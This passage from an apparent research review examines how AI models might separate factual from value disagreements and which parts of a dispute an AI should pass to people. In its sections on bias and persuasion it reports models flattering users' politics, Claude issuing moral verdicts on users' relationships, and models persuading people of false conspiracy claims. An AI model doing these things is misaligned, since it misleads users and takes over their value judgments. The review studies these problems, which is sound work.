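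The sample has other limits. One host chose all the guests, and the researchers note that his show tends to focus on scientific and technological arguments. The interviews run from 2018 to 2026, and the method pairs people who spoke years apart. Dalio appeared in episode 54 and Altman in episode 367, about three years later. Some disagreements about the future of AI may exist only because the later guest had seen more of its development.

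### Values that people leave unstated

Guests rarely left facts and forecasts unstated, but the models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises. The researchers suggest that people leave out values they think everyone shares. If the models infer those values wrongly, they could report a value disagreement that doesn't exist or miss a real one.

People also find it hard to identify what an argument leaves out. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026), trained annotators read 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 and immigration. They agreed only moderately about whether each tweet contained an argument with an unstated part (0.516, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Deciding what the unstated part is should be harder still. A podcast guest who talks for two or three hours gives more clues than a tweet does, so the models may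 have had an easier task. But Pastor and Oostdijk warn that filling in another person's premises risks creating a straw man.

Koçak and colleagues offer two defences. First, their method recovers unstated values instead of ignoring them, so those values can still show up as disagreements. That is true, but it doesn't show that the models recover the right values. Second, the eight-week adversarial collaboration on AI risk gave participants every chance to bring up their values, and it too traced their disagreement to facts. This is weaker support than it seems, because participants who were estimating the probability of a catastrophe had little reason to bring up their values.

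Even a model that fills every gap sensibly can miss a value disagreement. Suppose Ana says the town should adopt the lower speed limit because it would prevent 4 serious injuries a year, and Ben says the town shouldn't because it would prevent only 1. A model might add that Ana thinks preventing 4 injuries is worth the delay and that Ben thinks preventing 1 isn't. Both additions are correct, and they don't contradict each other, since Ana agrees that preventing 1 injury isn't worth the delay. The only contradiction left is over how many injuries the limit would prevent, so the dispute looks purely factual.

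But Ben would oppose the limit even if it prevented 4 injuries. No model could learn this from what he said, because he never mentioned his threshold. Someone has to ask him what he would want if Ana's figure were right.

A related limitation is that the shares in the table count every root disagreement equally, though one difference in values can keep two people in disagreement after they have settled nine factual questions. The method therefore shows what people contradict each other about, but doesn't measure how much they would still disagree about values if they agreed on the facts.

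### Can a model name the cruxes?

A simpler approach would be to ask a model which questions would change people's minds. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested an easier version in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, where models predicted where their own forecasts would differ.

In the main test, a model read scouting reports on the teams in 59 college basketball games and predicted which factual questions would divide forecasts of the winner. The researchers then found the questions that actually divided nine forecasts by the same model, based on the same reports. They grouped questions with similar meanings and counted how many groups contained both a predicted question and an actual one. Only 13.4% did, compared with the 39.2% expected from shuffling the "predicted" and "actual" labels at random. On 15 events from the forecasting site Metaculus, the figures were 39.9% and 70.9%,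 but those forecasts drew on web searches that the predicting model hadn't seen.

Doing worse than chance means the predicted and actual cruxes were about systematically different things. For one game, the model predicted that its forecasts would differ over whether free throws would be decisive, but one thing they actually differed over was whether a team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier match. The predicted cruxes may still have been useful, because the test gave trivial and important questions the same weight. Asking for more specific cruxes narrowed the gap by about a third, but only by lowering the chance figure.

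Reber and colleagues also describe CruxBench, a benchmark that scores a model's crux by how far the answer to it moves a prediction market. The best model scored 0.016 bits of information, compared with 0.007 for choosing a moment at random.

Models also have trouble judging what changes people's minds. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and publicly acknowledge replies that change it. Eight models each played the person who wrote a post and judged whether a reply had changed the poster's view. The best model's agreement with the real posters was only 0.178 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

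None of these tests asked a model to predict what would divide two particular people, and the crux tests covered only factual questions. Still, they are a reason to compare arguments people have already made, as Koçak's method does, rather than ask a chatbot to guess the cruxes.

### When the categories are unclear

Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 sort 2,262 posts by their main claim. It labelled 28.0% as claims of fact, 44.7% as claims of value and 27.3% as claims about policy. Two members of the research team also labelled 100 posts. Their agreement with each other was only 0.450, while the model's agreement was 0.454 with one and 0.683 with the other. The model therefore did about as well as a person on a task where people often disagree.

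These labels also describe a claim, not the dispute about it. Two people who disagree about the policy claim "Marijuana should be legalized" may differ over the drug's effects on health, whether the state should interfere, or both. Value claims can also rest on facts.

Some disagreements don't fit neatly into any category. The investor Marc Andreessen dismissed arguments for AI catastrophe partly because nobody can test them, while the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky takes such arguments seriously. Koçak and colleagues classed this as a value disagreement, under their rule for disputes over whether evidence is good enough to justify a belief or an action. But two people can disagree about how much an argument proves without wanting different things. The researchers reclassified only a handful of cases by hand, so the rule barely affected their totals. They acknowledge that such disputes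 may need their own category.

Definitions cause similar trouble. In *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (Gara, 2026), nine language models rated political parties in the Middle East and North Africa on scales from −10 to +10. One scale ran from anti-regime to pro-regime. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, which overthrew the Syrian government and now rules the country, got −9 or −10 from five models and between +7 and +8 from the other four. The models agreed about what the group had done but differed over whether "the regime" meant the government it had toppled or the one it now runs.

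Three language models then classified the disagreement in the 22 most divided ratings on that scale. They attributed 64% of it to interpretation, 18% to factual conflict and 18% to confusion about definitions. The interpretation category includes the question of what "the regime" means, although that could just as well count as definitional. Gara keeps the two categories apart because, even with a sharper definition, someone would still have to make a political judgment about which government counts.

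### Starting from worldviews

Existing systems look for the source of a disagreement. *TruthSplit* (Stieger, Terberger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model judges a user's argument from up to three of six worldviews, such as libertarian, communist or religious-conservative. Each worldview has a written profile of its values, principles and definitions. The argument's factual premises stay the same for every worldview, so the judgments differ mainly because the profiles do. The system therefore largely assumes where the disagreement comes from.

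For example, when someone argues that a universal basic income would reduce poverty, the social democratic profile gives collective welfare as a reason to support the policy, and the libertarian profile gives the violation of property rights as a reason to oppose it. A real libertarian might oppose the policy because they expect people to stop working, which is a factual belief. TruthSplit can list assumptions like this one, but it can't determine whether a particular person's opposition depends on them.

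This makes it more useful for teaching people how others might see an issue than for diagnosing a real dispute. In a test with 52 people from academic backgrounds, users rated the explanations of why worldviews diverge an average of 4.07 out of 5 for ease of understanding. The test didn't measure whether the explanations were correct. All the participants described themselves as politically centrist, so probably none of them was a libertarian or communist who could judge whether the system had represented their view fairly.

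### How much people have checked

The podcast study has the best human check. Two doctoral students read 30 of the summaries, extracted the arguments themselves, and then reviewed what the models had extracted. In November 2025, at least one student had reservations about 11 of 109 arguments. When they reviewed a newer version in June 2026, both accepted 196 of 200 arguments without reservation and found nothing invented.

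That is a good result for extracting arguments, but the students worked from summaries that models had written, so they wouldn't have noticed if a summary misrepresented an interview. They also saw the models' answers before judging them, and it is easier to accept a reasonable interpretation than to arrive at it yourself. Both reviews used the same 30 summaries, so if the researchers had improved the system in response to the first review, it would do better in the second than on new material.

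The students answered three questions, on whether they were satisfied, whether the models had invented anything and whether the models had left anything out. None was directly about the type labels, and the students didn't review the root test. The main evidence for those two steps is that the models agreed with each other. When DeepSeek and Claude found the same contradiction, they gave it the same type 83–87% of the time. In some of the remaining cases, the models may have confused causes with forecasts, which doesn't matter for separating facts from values.

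Agreement between models is weak evidence of accuracy, though, because they learn from much of the same text. In a small test, Gara had one model rate parties again after reading the parties' documents. Its ratings moved by an average of 3.7 points, while different models rating without the documents typically differed by about 2 points. The models may have agreed because they had learned the same impression of each party.

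| Study | What the models did | Human check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koçak and colleagues | Extracted arguments | Two students, 200 arguments | Accepted 196 without reservation |
| Koçak and colleagues | Labelled contradictions and found the roots | None | Models gave the same type 83–87% of the time |
| Chen and colleagues | Sorted claims into fact, value and policy | Two annotators, 100 posts | Agreement of 0.454 and 0.683 (0.450 between the annotators) |
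| Stieger and colleagues | Explained why worldviews disagree | Usability only | Accuracy not tested |
| Reber and colleagues | Predicted the cruxes of their own forecasts | None | Worse than chance |
| Gara | Classified why other models disagreed | None | Coders agreed on 76% of comparisons |

None of the studies asked the people who made the arguments whether the models' analysis was right. Nor has anyone tested whether settling a supposed root disagreement also settles the disagreements that stem from it. Researchers could do both with a few pairs of willing opponents.

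### What a wrong label costs

If a model labels a value disagreement as factual, people may pay for research that can't resolve it. An AI may also take one side's values for granted, for example by recommending the lower speed limit based only on casualty figures.

The opposite mistake, treating a factual dispute as one about values, leads people to negotiate over something they could look up. If lowering the limit would prevent only 1 injury but a model labels Ana and Ben's dispute as purely about values, they may compromise by lowering the limit on half the roads, which neither would want if they knew the facts.

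In the debate about AI and extinction, labelling a factual disagreement as one about values could discourage research into whether safeguards can keep up. The opposite mistake could leave people waiting for evidence when they also need to decide how much risk to accept in the meantime.

Even an accurate system would wrongly label many factual disagreements as being about values if most disagreements were factual. Suppose a model labels 1,000 disagreements, of which 900 are factual and 100 are about values, and is right 95% of the time for each kind. It would label 140 as being about values, but 45 of those, nearly a third, would be factual. It would label the other 860 as factual, including 5 that were about values.

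The 45 mistakes are easier to catch, because people who are told a question is about values can still ask for evidence. The other 5 are harder to find among so many correct labels, and people may not realise they had a choice. One way to look for them is to ask each side what it would want if the other side's facts were right.

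## Do today's AI systems settle the facts and leave the values open?

If someone asks a chatbot whether their town should lower its speed limit, the chatbot can estimate how many injuries the change would prevent, recommend a policy, or only list arguments for both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both publish rules for such cases. Roughly, their models should state well-supported facts plainly and avoid taking sides on contested moral and political questions.

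But the rules give little guidance on disputes that mix facts and values, and models don't always follow the rules. Some models respond differently to people with different politics, and some give moral verdicts on users' private lives. People change their factual beliefs after talking to an AI, but it is much less clear whether they also change their views on policy.

### What the developers' rules ask for

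OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a document called the Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) sorts questions by type:

- On a factual question, such as whether the Earth is flat, a model should emphasise "positions with the strongest scientific support".
- On a matter of taste, such as anchovy ice cream, it should chat and respect the user's preference.
- On a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally give relevant context "without taking a stance".

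The last rule has exceptions. A model should clearly call slavery and genocide wrong, and answer plainly when there is no moral ambiguity. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model should answer yes when asked whether it would be okay to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) has similar rules for political topics. Claude should be accurate and comprehensive about the facts, use neutral words where possible, and generally avoid "unsolicited political opinions", as most professionals who deal with the public do. Claude should also try to represent several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, so these documents affect more than public relations.

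Both companies therefore divide questions partly by whether people agree about the answer, and not only by whether the question concerns facts or values.

| | Little serious disagreement | Serious disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Factual question | Both companies want a plain answer | OpenAI emphasises the best-supported positions, and Anthropic wants several perspectives |
| Value question | OpenAI wants a plain answer, and Anthropic's rule about several perspectives doesn't apply | Both companies generally want the model not to take a side |

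It therefore matters whose agreement counts. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are warming the planet, but American voters are divided. Anthropic's phrase "empirical consensus" could refer to agreement within either group, although Anthropic also asks for accuracy, which suggests it means the scientists. OpenAI wants models to give each view attention in proportion to both how widely it is accepted and how much evidence supports it. These two measures conflict when a popular claim has almost no evidence.

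### Where mixed disputes fall

"Should euthanasia be legal?" is partly a factual question. Some people oppose legalisation because they expect doctors or relatives to pressure patients into dying, and evidence from places where euthanasia is legal can help test that expectation. But the context that OpenAI lists for moral questions is laws, social norms and cultural perspectives. The list doesn't mention evidence about consequences, though models may include it anyway.

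OpenAI's sample answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy has the same weakness. It lists extra revenue for public services, then gives opponents' view that higher taxes could discourage investment, and ends with the point that the decision involves revenue, economic effects and values. The answer is fair to both sides, but it gives no estimate of how much investment would fall. Economists have estimated such effects, and a model could include their estimates, along with how much they disagree, without recommending a tax rate.

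If the town received an answer like this, Ana and Ben would read that supporters of a lower speed limit expect fewer injuries and opponents worry about delays, which they already knew. They need an estimate of how many injuries the lower limit would prevent, and that might be enough to end their dispute.

Users also build factual claims into moral questions. Someone might ask, "Since the lower limit doesn't prevent any injuries, is it fair to drivers?" A model that only presented both sides on fairness would leave the false claim uncorrected. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update to the Model Spec in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

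Both companies let business customers change the defaults. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, it says no and argues against the policy. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the developer's instruction. Anthropic also lets businesses switch off balanced answers, for example in an app for practising debates.

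### The US government's version

The US government makes a similar distinction for the AI it buys. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set out two principles for language models. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

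The first principle covers facts and the second mostly covers values, but someone still has to decide which principle applies. The order's example of an ideological dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion. Suppose a model's answer includes the claim that employers call back applicants with some names less often than equally qualified applicants with other names. Researchers can test this factual claim with matched applications, but an official who regards the whole subject as ideological might still count the answer as a breach of neutrality.

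The order therefore leaves whoever enforces the contract to decide mixed disputes. It also comes from one side in some disputes it covers, which would be a problem whichever party wrote it.

### How closely models follow written rules

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested how well 16 models from six developers follow such published rules. They turned each rule into 20 test prompts and had language models judge whether the responses complied. When a company's own model did the judging, Anthropic's models followed their company's rules 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

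These figures are now mostly of historical interest because the models were already old in 2025 and the test used Anthropic's 2023 constitution. Some failures came from badly worded rules. One of OpenAI's rules limited models to generic advice in an emergency, so the judges marked down models that explained how to perform CPR.

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a larger test, with more than 300,000 scenarios, that looked for places where the rules conflict. In over 220,000 scenarios, at least one pair of models behaved significantly differently, and in more than 70,000 most of the models diverged. The researchers then compared five OpenAI models with the Model Spec. All five broke the rules 5 to 13 times as often in scenarios where models had disagreed a lot, and many of those scenarios set one principle against another.

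Mixed disputes seem likely to produce this kind of conflict. A model that reports strong evidence for one side may appear to favor that side, and avoiding that appearance may lead it to understate the evidence. The stress test wasn't designed to measure how often this happens.

### Equal treatment is different from accuracy

The best-known test of political neutrality comes from one of the developers. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A pair might ask a model to defend Democratic healthcare policy in one prompt and Republican healthcare policy in the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model answered both with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence, and recorded how often the models refused.

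| Model | Even-handed | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Not given |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Not given |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 9% |

Anthropic used Claude to grade Claude, although GPT-5 agreed with its grades on even-handedness 92% of the time. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested. The prompts were also mostly about American politics, and each was tested on its own, so a model that does well on the test could still drift towards a user's opinions in a long conversation.

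The test measures whether a model treats two requests alike, which is a reasonable goal when the disagreement is about values. It works less well for factual disagreements. If one user asks for research showing that humans are warming the climate and another asks for research showing that they aren't, an accurate model should give the first user much stronger evidence. A grader looking for equal evidence could count that difference as bias. A model could also get a perfect score by giving both users equally detailed false answers.

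So a high score is good evidence that a model will help both sides make their case, but not that it will identify which side has its facts right.

### Does it matter who is asking?

A model that settles facts should give Ana and Ben the same figure, whatever it knows about their politics. Many models have trouble doing this because of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Bisbee and colleagues in which models adjusted their agreement and confidence to fit a user's apparent ideology in most conversations.

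Elbouanani and colleagues looked for a different bias by testing whether one political side can persuade models more easily than the other. They rebuilt 5,376 debates from the website Debate.org as conversations between a person and a model. They also ran nearly 150,000 conversations in which a second model tried to persuade the first over five exchanges. The second model played a user with a particular political orientation, level of expertise and style of argument.

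Across both sets of conversations, models accepted arguments from left-leaning users more readily than from right-leaning ones. To test whether this was because the models already held left-leaning positions, the researchers had left-leaning and right-leaning users defend the same position. For example, both might oppose a tax increase, the left-leaning user because it would burden workers and the right-leaning user because the state was overreaching. The models still accepted the left-leaning user's arguments more readily. They also did so when two opponents argued in the same conversation.

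This doesn't mean that the models changed their factual answers to suit the left. The two users in the tax example share a conclusion, but their reasons appeal to different values. A model that rates an argument about the burden on workers as more compelling than one about state overreach favours one set of values, even if it would give both users the same estimate of the tax's effects. The arguments might also have differed in quality, though human reviewers checked that they were comparable.

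Still, this is a failure to leave values open, and it would be hard for a user to notice. The right-leaning user sees the model raise objections but doesn't see that it would have raised fewer against someone else.

The study tested four open models from the Qwen and Llama families, the largest with 70 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the leading commercial systems. The researchers also trained models further on articles about the same 52,304 topics from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, an AI-written rival from Elon Musk's company xAI. Changing the source could largely erase or reverse the bias. Developers can therefore use training data to reduce a model's bias or to choose which side it favours.

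### Models that play a partisan

Models show a more direct kind of factual bias when given a political identity. In *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*, Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2025) told eight models to answer as people with various backgrounds and politics. One task used the table of gun bans and crime rates that Kahan's group had given to Americans. Models with a political persona were up to 90% more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited that persona. In a second task, personas reduced models' ability to tell true news headlines from false ones by up to 9%. Instructions to reason carefully mostly didn't help.

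Those are the largest effects the researchers found, so a typical effect was smaller. The cause may also differ between models and people. A person may misread the gun control table to keep their standing in a group, but a model has no such standing to protect. It may instead be imitating how partisans write. Kahan's experiment is famous, so the model's training data probably included descriptions of partisans misreading that table.

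A company that gives its chatbot a conservative or progressive personality may intend to change only the chatbot's tone and values, but these results suggest that the chatbot's reading of the evidence could change too. Anyone who wants an AI to represent one side in a dispute should probably have a separate model, without a persona, work out the facts.

### When users hand over the value judgment

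People ask models for verdicts about their own lives more often than about politics. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai. They looked for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs about reality, making value judgments for them, or taking value-laden actions for them.

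The researchers illustrate the difference with someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI could convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, which would give them a false belief. It could pressure them into putting economic needs above the environment, which would replace their value judgment. Or it could write a public comment for them that doesn't express what they think.

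The most common severe problem, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, so severe cases of handing value judgments over to the AI were rarer still. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. But even if the rate were only 1 in 10,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 10,000 severe cases daily.

In some conversations, Claude called a partner or relative "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" and told the user what to do about the relationship without asking what the user valued. These are thick words, meaning they describe and evaluate at once. Claude had usually heard only one side of the story, so it had weak grounds even for the factual part.

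Rules about political neutrality do little to guide an AI's answers about a quarrel with a boyfriend, because it isn't a political controversy. OpenAI has another rule that partly covers such personal questions. In one of its examples, a user asks whether changed feelings mean a relationship is over. The model should help the user think about what has changed, and it breaks the rules if it answers yes.

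Users seem to like getting a verdict. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Developers often train models on human preferences, so this could push future models towards giving more verdicts. Sharma and colleagues also found that a model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more disempowering response higher. Among conversations with user feedback, these conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but different users may have started leaving feedback.

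The study measured the potential for harm because a transcript rarely shows whether someone's values changed. Asking for moral advice isn't harmful in itself, and the researchers accept that people can defer to others without losing touch with their own values. A user who asks, "Was I wrong to shout at my son?" may want an honest opinion, as they would from a friend. But some users regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

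### Do people accept an AI's facts?

Even an AI that settled every fact correctly would help only if people believed it. On X, users often tag the chatbot Grok under a post to ask whether the post is true. Elbouanani and colleagues cite a study of 41,735 such interactions, in which Grok mostly provided information but sometimes judged who was right or argued for one side.

Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) examined this kind of fact-checking on a much larger scale, using about 1.67 million requests that X users made to Grok and a rival bot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025. When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 53% of the time and flatly contradicted each other 14% of the time. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok's ratings matched those of human fact-checkers 55% of the time. The fact-checkers matched one another only 64% of the time, so many of the posts were hard to rate.

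The researchers also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading an AI's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, probably partly because Grok belongs to Elon Musk, whom most Americans associate with one side of politics. There was no such split for Perplexity. The participants in Kahan's study of experts were similarly selective about which scientists to believe.

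An AI can therefore convince people in both parties of facts, but it may lose that advantage if it has a partisan reputation. A town that wants Ana and Ben to accept the same injury figure should pick a system that neither of them associates with the other side.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The strongest evidence that an AI can change entrenched beliefs comes from Costello, Pennycook and Rand's *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024). They asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. Each participant then had a short conversation with GPT-4 Turbo, which tried to rebut that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker reviewed 128 of the model's claims and rated 99% of them true.

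Follow-up experiments suggest that people changed their minds mainly because of the evidence. Many psychologists had thought that people hold such beliefs to satisfy needs such as feeling special or in control, in which case evidence shouldn't help much. When researchers told the model to persuade people without using facts, the effect largely disappeared. The conversations also worked about equally well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. The advantage of an AI may be mostly that it can draw on the details of every theory and go through them at length.

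False claims seem to persuade people too. In a 2026 study of 2,724 Americans, Costello and colleagues had GPT-4o argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The model was about as effective at increasing belief as at reducing it. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and a later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief. People's willingness to change their minds is useful only if the AI is accurate, which they can't easily check.

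### Whether policy views follow

These experiments mostly measured what people believed, and sometimes what they intended to do, such as whether they would unfollow accounts that promoted the theory. They don't show whether people changed their views on policy. A person who stops believing that the government staged a terrorist attack could still want the same foreign policy. In most of the earlier experiments on immigration, correcting a belief had little effect on policy views, and it isn't clear that a correction from an AI would have more.

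Conversations with AI can change people's policy views when the AI is used to persuade. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. Models were most persuasive when their arguments contained many factual claims, but the techniques that made them more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

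This doesn't necessarily show that facts drive policy views, because the models were arguing for one side. They could choose whichever facts helped and mention the values that made those facts seem important. A person who changed their mind may have learned something new, or may have heard only the evidence for that side.

A fairer test would use an AI that isn't arguing for a side. If it showed people good evidence that a figure was past their own threshold for changing their vote, and most of them then changed it, that would suggest an AI can end some policy disputes just by settling the facts.

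## Which part of a dispute should an AI pass to people?

Even an AI that could divide a dispute perfectly would need a rule for what to do with the parts. If Ana and Ben's town asks an AI whether to lower its speed limit, the AI could answer the whole question, hand the whole question back, or settle some of it and escalate the rest. Here are five possible policies:

| Policy | What the AI settles | What it escalates |
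|---|---|---|
| Everything contested | Only what nobody disputes | The number of injuries prevented and what each is worth |
| Factual disputes only | What an injury is worth | The number of injuries |
| Value disputes only | The number of injuries | What an injury is worth, even if the answer can't change the decision |
| Value remainder | The number of injuries | What an injury is worth, if Ana and Ben still disagree about the limit at that number |
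| Decisive input | Anything that can't change the decision | Whichever fact or value could change it |

The value-remainder and decisive-input policies look best, because under them the AI asks people only questions whose answers matter. But both depend heavily on a factual estimate, so whoever controls the estimate has a lot of power.

### Escalating everything contested

Under this policy, nobody has to accept an AI's answer to a question they dispute. The AI also doesn't have to distinguish factual disputes from value disputes, which nobody has shown it can do reliably.

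The obvious problem with passing everything to people is that they have limited time. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, point out that an AI that always escalates doesn't reduce the work it was meant to take over. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds that a question the AI could have answered itself may delay one that only a person can answer.

The policy is also easy to exploit, because anyone can make a fact contested by disputing it. A haulage firm that prefers the old speed limit could dispute sound injury data and force a vote on a settled question. Disagreement alone is therefore a poor reason to escalate. *DiscernBench* (2026), a test of how AI agents behave in institutions, instructs agents not to escalate merely because specialists disagreed.

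DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju suggest weighing costs instead. The AI should escalate if

chance it is wrong × cost of a mistake > cost of asking.

If a mistake is 4 times as bad as asking a person, the AI should act alone only when it is at least 75% sure, rising to 98% if a mistake is 50 times as bad.

The eight models tested followed no common rule for when to escalate. When told how accurate a prediction was likely to be, GPT-5-mini escalated about half the time at 53% accuracy, while GPT-5-nano escalated about half the time even at 91%. Most of the models also tended to overestimate their own accuracy. Training helped one small model a lot. It learned to weigh the downsides of each choice almost perfectly when it knew how accurate the prediction was, but made the right choice only about 84% of the time when it didn't. Models can apparently learn to weigh these downsides more easily than they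 can learn when they are likely to be wrong.

The rule also works only when an answer can be right or wrong. The researchers counted a prediction as right if it matched what people had decided. That test doesn't help with the worth of an injury, because Ana and Ben would decide differently.

### Escalating only the factual disputes

This policy makes sense when somebody has already settled the values. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) separates government decisions into three types. In the simplest type, such as deciding who gets a benefit, officials match the facts of a case to criteria that the law has mostly fixed. They mainly need to find out what happened, and often only the claimant or the employer knows.

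An AI may need to pass different parts of a dispute to different people. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) gives example rules under which an AI asks the customer for a missing fact that only the customer can supply. It escalates to an authorised employee when company policy requires a review or when only that employee could approve the request.

In the speed limit case, the policy gives each task to the wrong party. The AI would decide how much an injury matters, which it has no authority to do, and residents would have to forecast injuries, which a good analyst could probably do better.

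Some laws are also worded so that applying them requires a value judgment. *Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a worker who quits after a pay cut from $35 to $25 an hour, when similar jobs nearby pay $32 to $38. Whether the worker can claim unemployment benefits in Colorado depends partly on whether the cut was "unreasonable". Official guidance lists things to consider, such as whether the employer cut everyone's pay, but somebody still has to judge whether the cut was unreasonable.

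### Escalating every value dispute

The philosopher Christiano (2015) argues for a similar division between citizens and experts in *Democracy, Public Equality and the Modern State*. Citizens choose society's aims and how to trade them off when they conflict, and officials and experts work out how to achieve them. This keeps citizens "in the driver's seat" without requiring them to master every technical subject.

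Christiano's reason is that people have no shared public standard for who is a moral expert. If a state gave some people more power because their values were supposedly better, everyone else would have good reason to think their own interests counted for less. He is writing about human experts, but the argument also applies to an AI whose values the residents didn't choose.

Caputo reaches a similar conclusion about AI in government. Some decisions, such as how to balance a drug's safety against patients' access to it, depend on values that science can't supply. He thinks an AI should show who would gain or lose from each option, and leave the choice to democratic institutions.

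Robinson (2023) argues in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence* that it is less clear how an AI should handle moral disagreements than disagreements about facts or preferences. If two friends disagree about whether a cinema is open, an AI should try to find out. If they want different holidays, it should look for a compromise. But if they disagree about whether they are morally obliged to give their holiday money to charity, and there is a true answer, it isn't obvious whether the AI should look for a compromise, treat their opinions as evidence about that answer, or apply a moral theory.

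Robinson imagines an AI that makes the decision itself, so the argument applies only indirectly to escalation. A vote is one way of reaching a compromise, so an AI that sends every moral question to a vote has already taken a position on how to handle moral disagreement. Robinson suggests choosing the method with the least moral risk, which depends on how likely a moral mistake is and how bad it would be, but admits that this doesn't clearly favour any one method.

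It does help with easy cases. A vote on a speed limit carries little moral risk, since the town can reverse it next year, but a vote on whether a minority may practise its religion carries much more. Christiano also thinks a democratic decision loses its authority when it violates people's equal basic rights.

The practical objection is that many value disputes don't affect the decision. If the lower speed limit would prevent only 1 serious injury a year, asking the town what an injury is worth wastes people's time.

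### Working out what to escalate

The value-remainder policy avoids that waste. The AI estimates how many injuries the lower limit would prevent and compares the estimate with Ana's threshold of 2.5 and Ben's of 5. It passes the value question to people only if the estimate falls between the two thresholds. Under the decisive-input policy, the AI uses a range instead of a single estimate and checks what could still change the decision.

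| Injuries prevented, according to the evidence | What Ana and Ben want | What to escalate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | Both oppose the limit | Nothing |
| 3 to 4 | Ana supports it, Ben opposes it | The value question |
| 6 to 8 | Both support it | Nothing |
| 1 to 6 | Either could end up on either side | The factual question first |

The two policies give the same advice when the range is narrow, but they can differ when it runs from 1 to 6. An AI that used only the midpoint, 3.5, would ask the town to vote on what an injury is worth. That vote might be unnecessary, because if every number from 1 to 6 is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the true one is below 2.5 or above 5, where Ana and Ben agree. It makes sense to look for better evidence first, since the number matters whichever of them sets the values, and their values matter only if it is between 2.5 and 5.

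That evidence may not be worth collecting, though. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an AI weigh the expected gain from asking a question against the burden on the person who answers. The same approach works for a traffic study. Without one, Ana would adopt the limit, because it should prevent 3.5 injuries on average. There is a 30% chance that the true number is below 2.5. In those cases, it would average 1.75, and the limit would do 15,000 hours' more harm than good each year by her values. A perfect study would prevent that mistake, so it is worth 0.3 × 15,000 = 4,500 hours a year to her.

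Without a study, Ben would keep the old limit. The new one has a 20% chance of preventing more than 5 injuries, and in those cases he would miss out on an average of 5,000 hours a year. The study is therefore worth 1,000 hours a year to him.

Both should want the study if it took 300 hours of staff time. But if it took three years, Ana would have a good reason to refuse, because by her values the town would lose an expected 20,000 hours for every year it waited. A town that can't wait should ask people the value question now and show them the whole range.

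Both policies depend on knowing people's thresholds beforehand. An AI can only say that 1.5 injuries is too few to matter because Ana and Ben have already said what an injury is worth to them. A town could ask residents once what they would support at different numbers of injuries, then use the answers for many roads.

The AI also has to ask enough people. Carla opposes the lower limit however many injuries it prevents. If the evidence shows it would prevent 6 to 8 and the AI has consulted only Ana and Ben, it will recommend the limit without hearing her objection. In a real town, somebody will nearly always object, so the town has to decide how much opposition is enough to call a vote. The AI shouldn't make that decision alone, because it is another value judgment.

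### Can an AI find the decisive question?

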